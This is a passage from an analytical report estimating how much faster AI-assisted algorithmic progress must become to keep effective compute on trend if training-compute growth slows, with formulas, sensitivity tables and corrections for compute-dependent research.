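The problem will be much worse for any estimate based on 2026 models. Kwa (2026), a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, cites Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa stresses that this doesn't mean eight times as much research, since coding is only part of the job. It would still be surprising if none of the extra code had led to better algorithms.

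Hiring causes a similar problem. Tadepalli estimates that research staff at leading AI companies grows about 2.4x a year (a growth rate of 0.86). The measured rates of progress depended partly on this hiring. If companies stopped expanding their research teams when they stopped increasing their compute budgets, progress without AI assistance would probably slow, and even a baseline from before AI assistance would be too high.

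### Low, central and high values

The low value is 2x a year, close to the bottom of the 2024 interval. An example from *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* supports it. Nanochat, a small open-source project, matches the performance of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, for about $73 of computing. OpenAI's original run cost about $43,000, so the cost fell 600-fold in seven years. The essay attributes roughly sixfold to cheaper hardware, which leaves 100-fold for better data, methods and software, or 1.9x a year. These models are tiny and the split is a guess. The comparison also measures catch-up, so frontier progress could be even slower.

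For learning algorithms alone, excluding the Transformer, the essay estimates an even lower rate of about 1.3x a year, or less than tenfold in total since 2018. That is too low here because it leaves out better training data, which this report counts as algorithmic progress. But 2x a year may be about right if much of the measured progress depends on growing compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the gains from 2017 to 2023 to two changes whose benefit grows with scale.

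The central value is 3x a year, which is the 2024 estimate rounded up. That estimate has the cleanest baseline because it mostly predates AI assistance. Adding post-training would raise it, while removing gains that depended on growing compute would lower it, but the evidence on the size of either correction isn't good enough to justify moving far from 3x. Tadepalli's pooled estimate is close, at 2.5x, though it partly reflects running costs. Genewein and colleagues cite the newer figure of 6x for algorithms and put the growth of compute at 4x, but they adopt what they call a conservative 10x a year for effective compute as a whole, which also leaves 2.5x for algorithms.

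The high value is 6x a year, the central estimate of the 2025 paper by Ho and colleagues and about the top of the 2024 interval. It is the right choice if post-training keeps producing gains as large as those of recent years, and if AI assistance contributed little to them. The true rate could be higher (Ho guesses 10x), but the evidence comes from a short period that included the arrival of reasoning models and may have included help from AI. MIRI's 16x to 60x is a rate of catching up to the frontier, so it doesn't justify a higher value for progress at the frontier. As continuous growth rates, the three values are 0.69, 1.10 and 1.79 a year.

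## Calculating the required multiplier

The required multiplier depends on how fast training compute grew before the slowdown, how fast it grows afterwards, and how fast algorithms ordinarily improve. With the central values of 4x, 1.4x and 3x a year, the multiplier is 1.96.

### Deriving the formula

Let C be the yearly growth factor of training compute before the slowdown, C′ the factor after it, and A the usual yearly factor of algorithmic progress. Before the slowdown, effective compute grows by a factor of C × A each year.

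Let m be the required multiplier. If algorithms improve at m times their ordinary rate, each year brings m years' worth of ordinary progress, which multiplies efficiency by Aᵐ. Effective compute stays on trend if it still grows by the old factor:

C′ × Aᵐ = C × A

Taking logarithms turns the products into sums:

ln C′ + m ln A = ln C + ln A

Subtracting ln C′ from both sides and dividing by ln A gives the multiplier:

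m = 1 + ln(C/C′) / ln A

The 1 is the progress that algorithms were already making, and the fraction is the extra progress needed. Its numerator is the growth rate that training compute has lost, and its denominator is the growth rate that algorithms ordinarily supply, so the fraction is how many extra years of ordinary progress researchers must fit into each year. If compute doesn't slow down, C/C′ is 1, its logarithm is zero, and the multiplier is 1.

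The formula doesn't depend on how much capability a given increase in effective compute adds. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* models the growth rate of the time horizon as a constant, about 0.45, times the sum of the growth rates of training compute and algorithms. On that estimate, ten times the effective compute lets AI systems complete tasks nearly three times as long. The constant is the same before and after the slowdown, so it cancels out.

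### The central case

Compute used to grow 4x a year and now grows 1.4x, so each year's growth falls short by a factor of 4/1.4 = 2.86. The natural logarithm of 2.86 is 1.05 and the natural logarithm of 3 is 1.10. Dividing the first by the second gives 0.96, and adding 1 gives the required multiplier, 1.96.

If algorithms improve at 1.96 times their ordinary rate, they increase effective compute 8.6x a year instead of 3x. Multiplying 8.6 by the remaining 1.4x of compute growth gives 12x, the same as before the slowdown. The compute needed for a fixed capability ordinarily halves about every seven and a half months, but it would have to halve about every four months to keep effective compute on trend.

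The required multiplier is close to two only because the missing factor of 2.86 is close to a normal year's algorithmic gain of 3x. If both factors were 3, researchers would need exactly one extra year of progress each year, which is a multiplier of two.

If algorithmic progress doesn't speed up, effective compute grows 4.2x a year, which is 58 per cent of the old growth rate. Progress that used to take ten years would take about seventeen. Algorithms would still supply most of that growth. If algorithmic progress speeds up enough to keep the old trend, its share of growth rises from 44 to 86 per cent.

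### How the answer changes with the inputs

The table applies the formula to other values. The results are the author's arithmetic, not published estimates.

| Compute growth before and after | Algorithms 2x a year | 3x | 6x | 10x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4x, then 2x | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| 4x, then 1.4x | 2.5 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 4x, then no growth | 3.0 | 2.3 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| 5x, then 2x | 2.3 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
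| 5x, then 1.4x | 2.8 | 2.2 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| 5x, then no growth | 3.3 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 1.7 |

The multiplier depends most on the ordinary rate of algorithmic progress, then on the growth of compute after the slowdown, and least on past compute growth. If algorithms improve 3x a year, using 4x instead of 5x for past compute growth changes the multiplier by only 0.2. Epoch AI has itself described frontier compute growth since 2018 as closer to 4x.

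The multiplier is lower when efficiency ordinarily improves faster, because researchers need less time to make up for the missing compute. In the central case, they have to find an extra 2.86x of efficiency every year. This would ordinarily take them eleven and a half months if efficiency improves 3x a year, seven months at 6x, and eighteen months at 2x.

A lower multiplier can still require larger algorithmic gains. If algorithms ordinarily improve 6x a year, effective compute was growing 24x a year before the slowdown, and algorithms must improve 17x a year to maintain that growth. That is twice the gain needed in the central case, even though the multiplier is only 1.6.

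The multiplier is also more sensitive to a low estimate of algorithmic progress than to a high one. Lowering the ordinary rate from 3x to 2x adds 0.56 to the multiplier, whereas doubling it to 6x subtracts only 0.37. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* separately estimates the rate at 3.5x, based on how fast the time horizon has grown, which gives a multiplier of 1.8. The 95 per cent confidence interval for that rate runs from about 1.9x to 37x, which gives multipliers from 2.6 down to 1.3.

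Errors in the inputs can also compound. That paper estimates algorithmic progress by subtracting the growth rate of training compute from that of effective compute, so an error in compute growth causes an opposite error in algorithmic progress. Suppose the 3.5x estimate assumes that compute grew 4x a year, when it really grew 5x. Algorithmic progress would then be only 2.8x a year. It would have to make up for more lost growth from a slower ordinary rate, so the multiplier would rise from 1.8 to 2.2. Correcting only the compute figure would give 2.0.

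### Dividing the growth factors

Dividing 4 by 1.4 gives 2.9, the factor by which each year's efficiency gain must increase. The easiest mistake is to read this as how many times as fast algorithms must improve. Dividing 8.6 by 3 gives the same number, and reading that result as a speed is wrong for the same reason.

A multiplier of 2.86 is too high, as putting it back into the calculation shows. If algorithmic progress ran at 2.86 times its ordinary rate, algorithms would improve 23x a year. With compute growing 1.4x a year, effective compute would grow 32x a year, far above the required 12x.

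Dividing one growth factor by the other is also wrong because the result depends on the length of the period. Over two years, compute grows 16x on the old trend and 1.96x on the new one, so dividing gives 8.2. Over six months, it gives 1.7. The speed-up that researchers need can't depend on the period chosen. The ratio of the growth factors' logarithms stays the same, because doubling the period doubles both logarithms.

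Dividing the growth rates of compute, 1.39 by 0.34, also doesn't give the required multiplier. The result, 4.1, measures how much compute growth has slowed but leaves out how much algorithms were contributing.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, calculates the effect of faster progress correctly in a footnote. In its example, doubling the rate of progress squares the annual growth factor for effective compute, from 9x to 81x.

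### Mistaking a one-off gain for a faster rate

A single discovery that cuts the compute needed for a given capability, but doesn't speed up later discoveries, can offset a slowdown only temporarily. In the central case, training compute is below its old trend by a factor of 2.86 after one year, 8.2 after two and 23 after three. A one-off gain of 10x, roughly what Epoch AI estimated for early reasoning models on some tests, would cover the gap for a little over two years. After that, effective compute would fall further and further below trend.

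Measuring over too short a period can make a one-time gain look like a large speed-up. Suppose algorithms improve 3x a year, and one year someone also makes a 10x discovery. Efficiency grows 30x that year, which is 3.1 times the ordinary rate on a logarithmic scale, but the next year it grows 3x again. On a logarithmic graph, the discovery raises the line once without changing its later slope, while a lasting speed-up makes the line steeper. Telling them apart requires measurements from well after the jump.

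A one-off jump in capability and a faster rate of progress sometimes occur together. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted separate trends to reasoning models and to other models, allowing both the level and the slope to differ. On three of four measures of capability, reasoning models showed a one-off jump followed by progress roughly two to three times as fast. The fourth measure, which gives models only five attempts to write working code and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

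That is fairly good evidence that reasoning models brought more than a one-off gain, at least in maths and programming. But other accelerating curves fitted the data about as well, so the size of the change is uncertain. The trends also reflect growth in compute, so a slope twice as steep doesn't imply that algorithms improved twice as fast.

### Changing the target trend

The central case targets 12x annual growth in effective compute, and this target has to stay the same throughout the calculation. Switching to the faster capability growth since 2024, while still estimating the ordinary rate of algorithmic progress from earlier data, would raise the required multiplier. If the new target were twice the old growth rate, effective compute would have to grow 144x a year (12 squared). Algorithms would have to supply a factor of 103, so the required multiplier would be 4.2 instead of 1.96. Most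 of the increase would come from the faster target, not from the slowdown in compute.

The mistake can also make the task look too easy. After a few years of slower growth, people may regard 4.2x a year as normal. Even a small speed-up would then put progress above trend, although effective compute would still be falling behind its pre-slowdown path.

The measured trend can also change when the test changes. When METR (2026) revised the set of tasks it uses to measure time horizons, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 per cent, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 per cent. The estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. Comparing a target based on the old tasks with a result from the new ones would therefore make progress appear 1.2 times as fast, even though no model had improved. Recalculating the old trend with the new tasks avoids this error.

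### When the speed-up falls short

Suppose AI assistance makes algorithms improve 1.3 times as fast as usual for three years. That is a cautious figure by current standards. METR's central estimate, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), is that Anthropic is improving its models' capabilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR adds that it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 (quoted in thezvi, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). These figures describe capabilities as a whole, so using 1.3 for algorithms alone is only an illustration.

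If algorithms improve at 1.3 times the ordinary rate, their efficiency grows 4.2x a year. With compute growing 1.4x a year, effective compute grows 5.8x a year instead of 12x. Over three years it grows about 200-fold, a factor of 8.7 less than the 1,728-fold growth on the old trend.

With a speed-up of 1.3, effective compute would be 8.7 times below trend after three years, which is about ten months of growth at the old rate. Without any speed-up, it would be 23 times below trend, or about fifteen months behind. The speed-up therefore recovers about a third of the lost time.

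The gap would be much smaller if the slowdown were milder and compute still grew 2x a year. The same speed-up would then leave effective compute at a third of its trend level after three years, a delay of a little over five months.

Catching up afterwards takes more than the required multiplier of 1.96. Algorithms would have to improve at 2.6 times their ordinary rate to close the 8.7-fold gap over the following three years, or at 3.9 times that rate to close it in one year.

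Progress in particular fields might slow less than the overall figure suggests. CSET expects researchers to respond to slower compute growth partly by focusing on methods for specific applications, and cites AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein shapes, as an example of what such methods can achieve.

### Assumptions that make this a lower bound

For any given inputs, the result is best read as a minimum, because several of the formula's assumptions keep the required multiplier low.

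The calculation assumes that the ordinary rate stays at 3x a year even if companies hire fewer researchers or researchers have less compute for experiments.

Another assumption is that algorithmic gains are the same size at every scale of training. *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (ansonwhho, 2024) points out that the algorithms of 2020 and 2024 can be compared by how much more compute the old ones need to match the new ones, or by how much less the new ones need to match the old ones. The two measures give the same answer if the gain doesn't depend on scale. Otherwise they can differ, and there is little experimental evidence on how much.

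Suppose half the ordinary growth rate comes from old methods that work better as training runs get larger, and that this half shrinks in proportion to the growth rate of compute. In the central case, new research would then have to contribute 3.7 times as much as usual, rather than about twice as much.

Nobody knows what share of progress depends on scale. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) used small language models to separate methods that help at any scale from methods that help mainly in large training runs. The methods that help at any scale gave a combined gain of up to 3.5x. The others made the smallest models worse and performed about as well as the baseline in larger ones. These results fit the view that some gains depend on scale, but the models were too small to show how much of the progress at the frontier does. Epoch AI also notes that capabilities kept improving over a recent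 year in which training compute grew little, which is easier to explain by better data than by old methods benefiting from scale.

The formula also assumes that the speed-up happens immediately. If algorithmic progress instead accelerated steadily from its ordinary rate to 1.96 times that rate over two years, effective compute would end up a factor of 2.86 below trend, the same shortfall as after one year with no speed-up.

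The speed-up must then last as long as the slowdown does. Over five years, algorithms improving 8.6x a year would cut the compute needed for a fixed capability about 46,000-fold, compared with 243-fold at the ordinary rate. Researchers would have to make nearly ten years' worth of ordinary progress in five years, without running short of good ideas any sooner.

The multiplier measures how fast algorithms improve, not how much work goes into improving them. Anthropic's policy says that making researchers twice as productive doesn't necessarily double the rate of progress. If extra effort brings diminishing returns, AI would have to raise researchers' productivity by more than the multiplier to keep effective compute on trend.

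## Correcting for research that itself needs compute

The multiplier of 1.96 assumes that, without help from AI, algorithms would keep improving 3x a year after compute slows down. That rate is probably too high, because researchers would also have less compute for experiments than on the old trend.

The correction depends on how much of past algorithmic progress came from growing compute. If all of it did, unassisted progress eventually falls from 3x a year to about 1.3x, and the required multiplier rises to about 8. If 70 per cent did, the multiplier rises to about 4. Both increases take years.

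### A growth law for algorithms

In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker borrow a law that economists use for research in general. Let Q be the efficiency of algorithms and E the compute that goes into experiments. The growth rate of Q is proportional to

E^λ / Q^β

The exponent λ measures how much algorithmic progress speeds up with more experiments. If λ is 0.4, ten times the experiment compute makes algorithms improve 2.5 times as fast. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, then once algorithms are 100 times as efficient, the same experiment compute makes their efficiency grow at a tenth of the original rate.

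For algorithms to improve at a steady rate, the top of the fraction has to grow as fast as the bottom. This means λ times the growth rate of E must equal β times the growth rate of Q, so algorithms settle at a growth rate λ/β times that of experiment compute. If experiment compute stopped growing, progress would slow towards zero, because each improvement makes the next one harder to find.

The rest of the derivation links this to the time horizon, which Whitfill, Snodin and Becker assume depends only on effective compute. The horizon's growth rate is then some number times the sum of the growth rates of training compute and algorithms. They also assume that training and experiments take fixed shares of a company's research compute, so both slow down together. From 2019 to 2025 the horizon and research compute each grew at a steady rate, which is only possible if the number linking them was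 constant too. Halving the growth rate of compute then halves both terms of the sum, and so the growth rate of the horizon.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker left labour out of this law because they find it plausible that compute is the main bottleneck, and because leaving it out makes the result simpler. They acknowledge that this rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems speed up their own improvement without more hardware. Because they assume that extra labour, human or artificial, makes no difference, their paper can't be evidence that AI assistance would fail to offset a slowdown. It is more useful as a model of what happens without AI assistance.

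An appendix adds human researchers back in. If staff grows 1.6x a year, halving the growth of compute cuts the growth of the horizon by about 45 per cent instead of 50. This small change makes a much larger difference to the required multiplier.

### The evidence for the law, and the delays it implies

If the theory is right, a plot of the logarithm of the time horizon against the logarithm of training compute should be a rising straight line for models built with the same methods, and the slope should be the same for different methods. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker checked this on Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, two families of open models that each come in several sizes. They estimated the Qwen models' horizons from benchmark scores and the Llama models' horizons by running METR's own tasks, though less carefully than METR normally does.

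They gave each combination of model family and benchmark its own starting level and fitted a single slope to all 30 points. That slope explained 90.6 per cent of the remaining variation. The points level off somewhat at the top, perhaps because Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same text, which left the largest model with too little data for its size. Replacing each model's actual compute with the least compute that could have reached the same training loss raised the share explained to 94.9 per cent.

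That is a decent fit over about four orders of magnitude of compute, though Whitfill, Snodin and Becker don't consider it decisive. The bigger limitation is that the fit only tests how capability rises with training compute, not whether experiment compute drives algorithmic progress, and the corrected multiplier depends on the latter.

The projected delays are based on OpenAI's own forecast of its compute spending, in which growth stays near its old rate until about 2028 and then slows. Under this forecast, AI systems can do one-month tasks at 50 per cent reliability in 2033, instead of 2029 on the old trend. At 80 per cent reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them has to happen after the slowdown. The delays are also longer if the levelling-off is real, with one-week tasks at 50 per cent reliability arriving seven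 years late instead of two.

The projected dates are already outdated, because they assume that the horizon doubles every seven months, while METR's revised doubling time since 2024 is 89 days. This faster growth is also hard to reconcile with the theory, which requires the horizon and compute to have grown in step. Nothing suggests that compute growth more than doubled in 2024, so something else probably contributed, such as the arrival of reasoning models.

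### Correcting the central case

The corrected multipliers below are this report's own calculations, not published estimates. Before the slowdown, compute grew 4x a year and algorithms improved 3x a year. If growing compute was responsible for all algorithmic progress, λ/β is ln 3/ln 4 = 1.10/1.39 = 0.79. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of law and puts the corresponding ratio for all research inputs at about 1, because both algorithms and inputs have grown roughly 3x a year.

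When compute growth falls to 1.4x a year, its growth rate is 0.34, so the growth rate of algorithms eventually falls to 0.79 × 0.34 = 0.27, or 1.3x a year. Algorithms still need to improve 8.6x a year to keep effective compute on trend, which is a growth rate of 2.15. Dividing 2.15 by 0.27 gives a required multiplier of about 8.

Algorithms still have to improve at 1.96 times their old rate, not eight times. The multiplier is higher because it is measured against progress without AI, which has slowed greatly.

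The result is weaker if companies keep hiring human researchers. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which simulates how AI research might be automated, treats research effort as a combination of labour and experiment compute. One of its developers made a simplified calculation based on interviews and surveys, which suggest that ten times the experiment compute gives 2.5 times the research effort. In that calculation, experiment compute growing 2x to 3x a year multiplies research effort by 1.3 to 1.55, and a growing workforce multiplies it by a further 1.1 to 1.2. On those figures, compute accounts for about 70 per cent of the growth in research effort.

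In the central case, compute grows at 24 per cent of its old rate. If compute supplied 70 per cent of the growth in research effort and labour keeps growing as before, research effort grows at 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.24, or 47 per cent, of its old rate. Unassisted algorithmic progress then settles at 1.7x a year, and the required multiplier is 1.96/0.47, or about 4.2.

Two other sources give similar shares. Cunningham and colleagues point out that if companies spend their research budgets efficiently, an input's share of the cost shows how much research effort depends on it. They cite an estimate that salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing a model. With staff and compute both growing around 3x a year, compute would then supply two-thirds of the growth, and the multiplier would be just under 4. The appendix by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker gives labour more weight but slower growth.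 With its figures, compute's share in the central case is about 60 per cent and the multiplier is 3.5.

The table shows the eventual multiplier for different shares if algorithms normally improve 3x a year, compute previously grew 4x a year, and hiring continues at its old pace.

| Share of research growth due to compute | Compute slows to 2x | Slows to 1.4x | Stops growing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
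| 50% | 2.2 | 3.1 | 4.5 |
| 70% | 2.5 | 4.2 | 7.5 |
| 100% | 3.3 | 8.1 | no finite value |

The correction matters most when compute nearly stops growing. If compute stops growing entirely and nothing else drives research, unassisted progress gradually falls to zero, so no multiple of it is large enough to offset the slowdown. If compute still grows 2x a year, the required multiple is only 3.3, even under the most pessimistic assumption about compute's share in research.

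But hiring may slow too. If staff growth falls in proportion to compute growth, the multiplier goes back to 8, whatever compute's share is. If that share is 70 per cent and hiring stops, the multiplier reaches 11.5.

### Whether labour can stand in for experiments

All of this assumes that a given percentage increase in labour or compute always raises research effort by the same percentage, so enough extra labour can make up for any shortage of compute. If researchers instead need both in fixed proportions, extra AI labour quickly stops helping.

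In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Whitfill and Wu first estimated that compute and labour are strong substitutes. When they allowed for frontier experiments needing more compute over time, the two looked like strong complements. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, now call these findings inconclusive.

In the version where frontier experiments need a lot of compute, suppose useful experiments have to be a fixed fraction of the size of the largest training run. A slowdown then makes experiment compute grow more slowly, but the compute needed for each experiment also grows more slowly. The number of experiments a company can run each year stays about the same, so slower growth in experiment compute need not slow unassisted progress. The required multiplier would then be nearer 2 than 8, but AI labour would do much less to reach it.

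AI could also make better use of limited compute. The AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* thought it could catch subtle bugs, run tests at smaller scales and favour improvements that need no large experiments, such as better tools around the model. They still expected the time experiments take to limit progress, even with abundant AI labour.

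AI researchers use compute too. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI as saying in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding assistance had grown 100-fold in six months. That share presumably started out tiny, but if it keeps growing while total compute doesn't, coding assistants will take chips away from the experiments they are meant to speed up.

### Why a constant boost to productivity fades

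Research productivity is the research effort a company gets from a given amount of compute and staff. Suppose AI permanently doubles it just as compute growth slows. When ideas get harder to find, this constant boost doesn't produce constant extra growth, even though the doubling would be just enough by the simple calculation.

The survey-based figure of 2.5 times the research effort for ten times the compute gives a λ of 0.40, and β is then 0.50 if compute drove all past growth. With these values, doubling productivity makes algorithms improve 9x a year at first, slightly above the required 8.6x. Progress then slows because the easier ideas are used up sooner. The rate falls to 3.2x a year after one year and 1.9x after three, compared with 1.7x if AI had never helped. Eventually the rate returns to what it would have been without the boost, leaving algorithms about four times as efficient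 as they would otherwise be.

According to Cunningham and colleagues, progress sustains itself only if a 1 per cent rise in the efficiency of algorithms raises the number of new improvements by more than 1 per cent, with other inputs held fixed. Below that threshold, growth fades. Studies of industries from agriculture to semiconductors have found values well below it, and so have studies of past software progress, unless better AI also feeds back into the research.

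Keeping algorithms at 8.6x a year therefore requires productivity to keep rising. Research effort has to grow at 0.50 times the required rate of 2.15, which is 2.9x a year. Compute growth of 1.4x contributes 1.14x of that, so productivity has to grow about 2.6x a year (2.9 / 1.14), on top of the initial doubling. After three years, AI would have to make research around 33 times as productive as it would be without AI.

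That 33 is much higher than the required multiplier at the same date, about 4, because the algorithms would be so far ahead by then. A company that has kept to the old trend for three years has already found the ideas that an unassisted company would still be looking for, so its research must be far more than four times as productive to progress four times as fast. Claims about how much more productive AI makes researchers have to be compared with the 33, and claims about the speed of progress with the 4.

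The 2.6x figure depends on rough inputs. A survey behind the AI 2027 scenario implies that λ is 0.43, and another forecaster's rule of thumb is 0.5. These values raise the requirement to 2.8x and 3.3x a year. Adding human labour to the calculation also raises it. If a growing workforce supplied 30 per cent of past growth, then the same 3x a year took more research effort than compute alone suggests, and ideas must have been becoming harder to find more quickly. Productivity would have to rise 3.2x a year, even though the required multiplier is lower.

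No fixed set of AI tools could deliver this. Successive models might, if each one made research substantially more productive than the last.

### Algorithms that work better at larger scale

Slower compute growth can also reduce algorithmic progress without affecting research, because some methods save more compute in larger training runs, and those savings stop increasing when the runs stop growing.

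*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gives the best evidence on how large this effect has been. The researchers trained small models with and without various innovations, then extrapolated the results to larger runs. They could account for a total efficiency gain of 3,360x over the older LSTM design by 2023, at the scale of notable models. On a logarithmic scale, 88 per cent of that gain came from two changes that help more at larger scale: the switch to the Transformer, and the 2022 "Chinchilla" rule, under which developers spend more of their compute on data and less on making models bigger. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the decade's progress may have been worth only about 20x, less than the gain from hardware.

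(Summaries of the paper often give a different figure. MIT FutureTech, the lab behind it, reported 91 per cent for an earlier version, which extrapolated to the compute levels of 2025.)

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* uses that earlier version to estimate how fast algorithms would have improved if training runs had not grown. With actual growth, the compute needed for a given result halved about every 7 months. At a fixed 10¹⁸ FLOP, it would have halved about every 13 months, a 1.9x efficiency gain per year. So roughly half of measured progress depended on scale, the share assumed in the earlier example where new research had to contribute 3.7 times as much as usual. Even the slower rate comes almost entirely from the Transformer, and an invention that important may not come along in any given decade.

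The true share could be higher. The paper treats the gain from mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each word, as a constant 2x. Forethought cites two other studies that put the gain at 7x and 20x, and in both the gain grows with compute.

All these numbers warrant caution. The largest model in the experiments had about 29 million parameters, and the extrapolation covers several orders of magnitude. If the measured difference in scaling between LSTMs and Transformers is off by 25 per cent, the two changes still account for most of the gain, but the total changes a lot. The experiments also didn't test better training data, and the study stops in 2023, before reasoning models. Forethought suspects that the reinforcement learning behind those models depends on scale too, because a model has to solve some problems by itself before training can reward it for doing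 so, but no one has measured the size of this effect.

The measured rate of efficiency growth also depends on the baseline. A series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models becomes about 63 per cent more efficient each year relative to an LSTM, but has a constant 2x advantage over an ordinary Transformer.

The implications for a slowdown are uncertain. If the pattern of the past decade holds, unassisted progress will fall when training runs stop growing. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme version in which better algorithms are useless beyond the level that training compute can exploit, so no amount of AI research helps until compute catches up. But researchers may have found methods that suit large runs because they were planning for them. If compute stopped growing, they might look for other kinds of methods.

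Forethought adds that each new scale of computing may open up methods nobody could have found before. A slowdown at very large scale could then leave many ideas still to explore. Whether important advances need large amounts of compute to show their value is a key question in the debate over a software intelligence explosion, according to Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*. If advances do need that much compute, a compute slowdown would also make them harder to discover, because researchers won't run a large test of a method that looks mediocre in a small one.

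The multiplier of 8 is already based on the assumption that all algorithmic progress comes from growing compute, by whatever route, so correcting it for scale would count the same loss twice. The multiplier of 4 is based on attributing 30 per cent of progress to human labour. If some of that 30 per cent came from old methods working better at scale, 4 is too low.

### How long the slowdown in research would take

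The multipliers of 8 and 4 are based on the eventual pace of unassisted progress. Progress may take a long time to slow to that pace, because a company keeps its old chips and only gradually falls short of the number of experiments it would otherwise have run.

In a comment on *Slowdown After 2028*, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research guessed, with low confidence, that if AI companies stopped adding both compute and staff, the rate of algorithmic progress would take two or three years to halve. Part of his reasoning was that companies would learn to make better use of what they had once they were no longer expanding so fast. He also noted that companies need time to learn how to use much larger training runs well, so some of the benefit of past growth would still be to come.

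The growth law gives a similar answer. With λ at 0.40 and compute responsible for all past growth, the growth rate of algorithms halves 1.8 years after compute stops growing. If compute growth instead slows to 1.4x, the halving takes 2.9 years. This suggests that the guess and the growth law are compatible, but it isn't independent confirmation, since both rest partly on the judgement of people in the same small field.

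Whitfill, Snodin and Becker ignore this delay in their projections, arguing that algorithmic progress adjusts to the growth of compute within months. That is doubtful after a slowdown, because the speed of adjustment is proportional to λ times the growth rate of compute, so slower growth also means slower adjustment. With compute growing 1.4x a year, the gap between the current rate of algorithmic progress and its eventual rate would take two years to halve even if λ were as high as 1, and about five years if λ were 0.40. Their model therefore probably makes the first few years of a slowdown look worse than they would be.

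The table shows how the required multiplier would rise after compute growth drops from 4x to 1.4x, using the same values.

| Time since the slowdown | Compute drove all past research growth | Compute drove 70% |
|---|---|---|
| At once | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 1 year | 2.7 | 2.6 |
| 3 years | 4.0 | 3.4 |
| 5 years | 4.9 | 3.8 |
| Eventually | 8.1 | 4.2 |

The choice of assumption hardly matters for the first three years. The simple multiplier of 2 holds only at the start, and by the third year a multiplier of about 3.5 to 4 is more realistic. The difference between 4 and 8 matters only if the slowdown lasts a decade or more.

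The lag applies to the shortage of experiments, but gains that depend on the size of training runs would shrink as soon as the runs stopped growing so fast. If those gains make up half of algorithmic progress, as Forethought's figures suggest, the multiplier would start well above 2.

### A cut in compute compared with slower growth

A 2026 analysis based on the AI Futures Model estimated that cutting a company's research compute to a tenth would make progress about six times slower, with an 80 per cent interval from 3.5 to 8 times around that median. The estimate assumes that the cut applies equally to experiments, AI researchers and final training runs, and that compute stays frozen afterwards. It compares this company with one whose compute is frozen at the original level.

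The analysis treats AI development as one continuous training run, in which a better algorithm makes later computing more effective but doesn't improve computing already done. Right after the cut, effective compute therefore accumulates at a tenth of its former speed. Progress then partly recovers because algorithms keep improving, though more slowly. Because the company reaches each level of capability later, it has better algorithms by then than it would have had at that level without the cut.

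In the long run, the slowdown is 10 raised to the power (λ + β)/(1 + β). If ideas get harder to find very quickly, the power approaches 1 and the slowdown approaches tenfold. If they don't get harder to find at all, the power is λ and the slowdown comes only from the loss of research effort. With λ at 0.4, that is about 2.5 times. With the same λ and β at 0.5, the slowdown is four times, near the bottom of the published range. Most of the uncertainty in the sixfold estimate comes from not knowing how fast software is improving now. The median is nearer five if the cut comes two years before AI automates coding.

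A cut in computing power slows progress more once AI does the research, because the AI researchers run on the same chips as the experiments. One forecaster roughly estimates that a fivefold cut would slow algorithmic progress by a factor of about 2 with human researchers and about 3.5 with fully automated ones.

A one-time cut in compute slows progress most at the start, and progress then partly recovers. When compute instead grows more slowly, progress is almost unaffected at first but falls further behind each year. In the central case, training compute is a tenth of its old trend after 2.2 years, but the company still has about twice as much as when the slowdown began. It can therefore repeat every experiment it ran before, unlike a company that lost nine-tenths of its chips. For this reason, the sixfold figure can't be used as the required multiplier for a slowdown, even when compute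 is a tenth of its trend level.

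## Converting reported speed-ups into the same unit

The required multiplier is how much faster algorithms must improve. Most published claims about AI-assisted research are about other speed-ups, such as how much faster programmers finish tasks or test scores rise. Finishing coding tasks ten times as fast might make algorithms improve only 1.3 times as fast. The simple requirement of 1.96 corresponds to an overall speed-up in capabilities of 1.42, if measured while compute is still growing 4x a year.

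### From time saved to overall progress

Saving time on tasks raises each researcher's output, which adds to research effort. More research effort speeds up algorithmic progress, which speeds up overall progress in capabilities. The table defines each measure and gives illustrative values for a company whose researchers use AI for coding.

| Measure | What it compares, with AI and without | Example |
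|---|---|---|
| Time saved on a task | Hours needed to finish the same task | 10x |
| Output per researcher | Value of the work one researcher does | 1.7x |
| Research effort | Combined input of labour and experiment compute | 1.3x |
| Algorithmic progress | Growth rate of algorithmic efficiency | 1.3x at first |
| Overall capability progress | Growth rate of effective compute | 1.1x |

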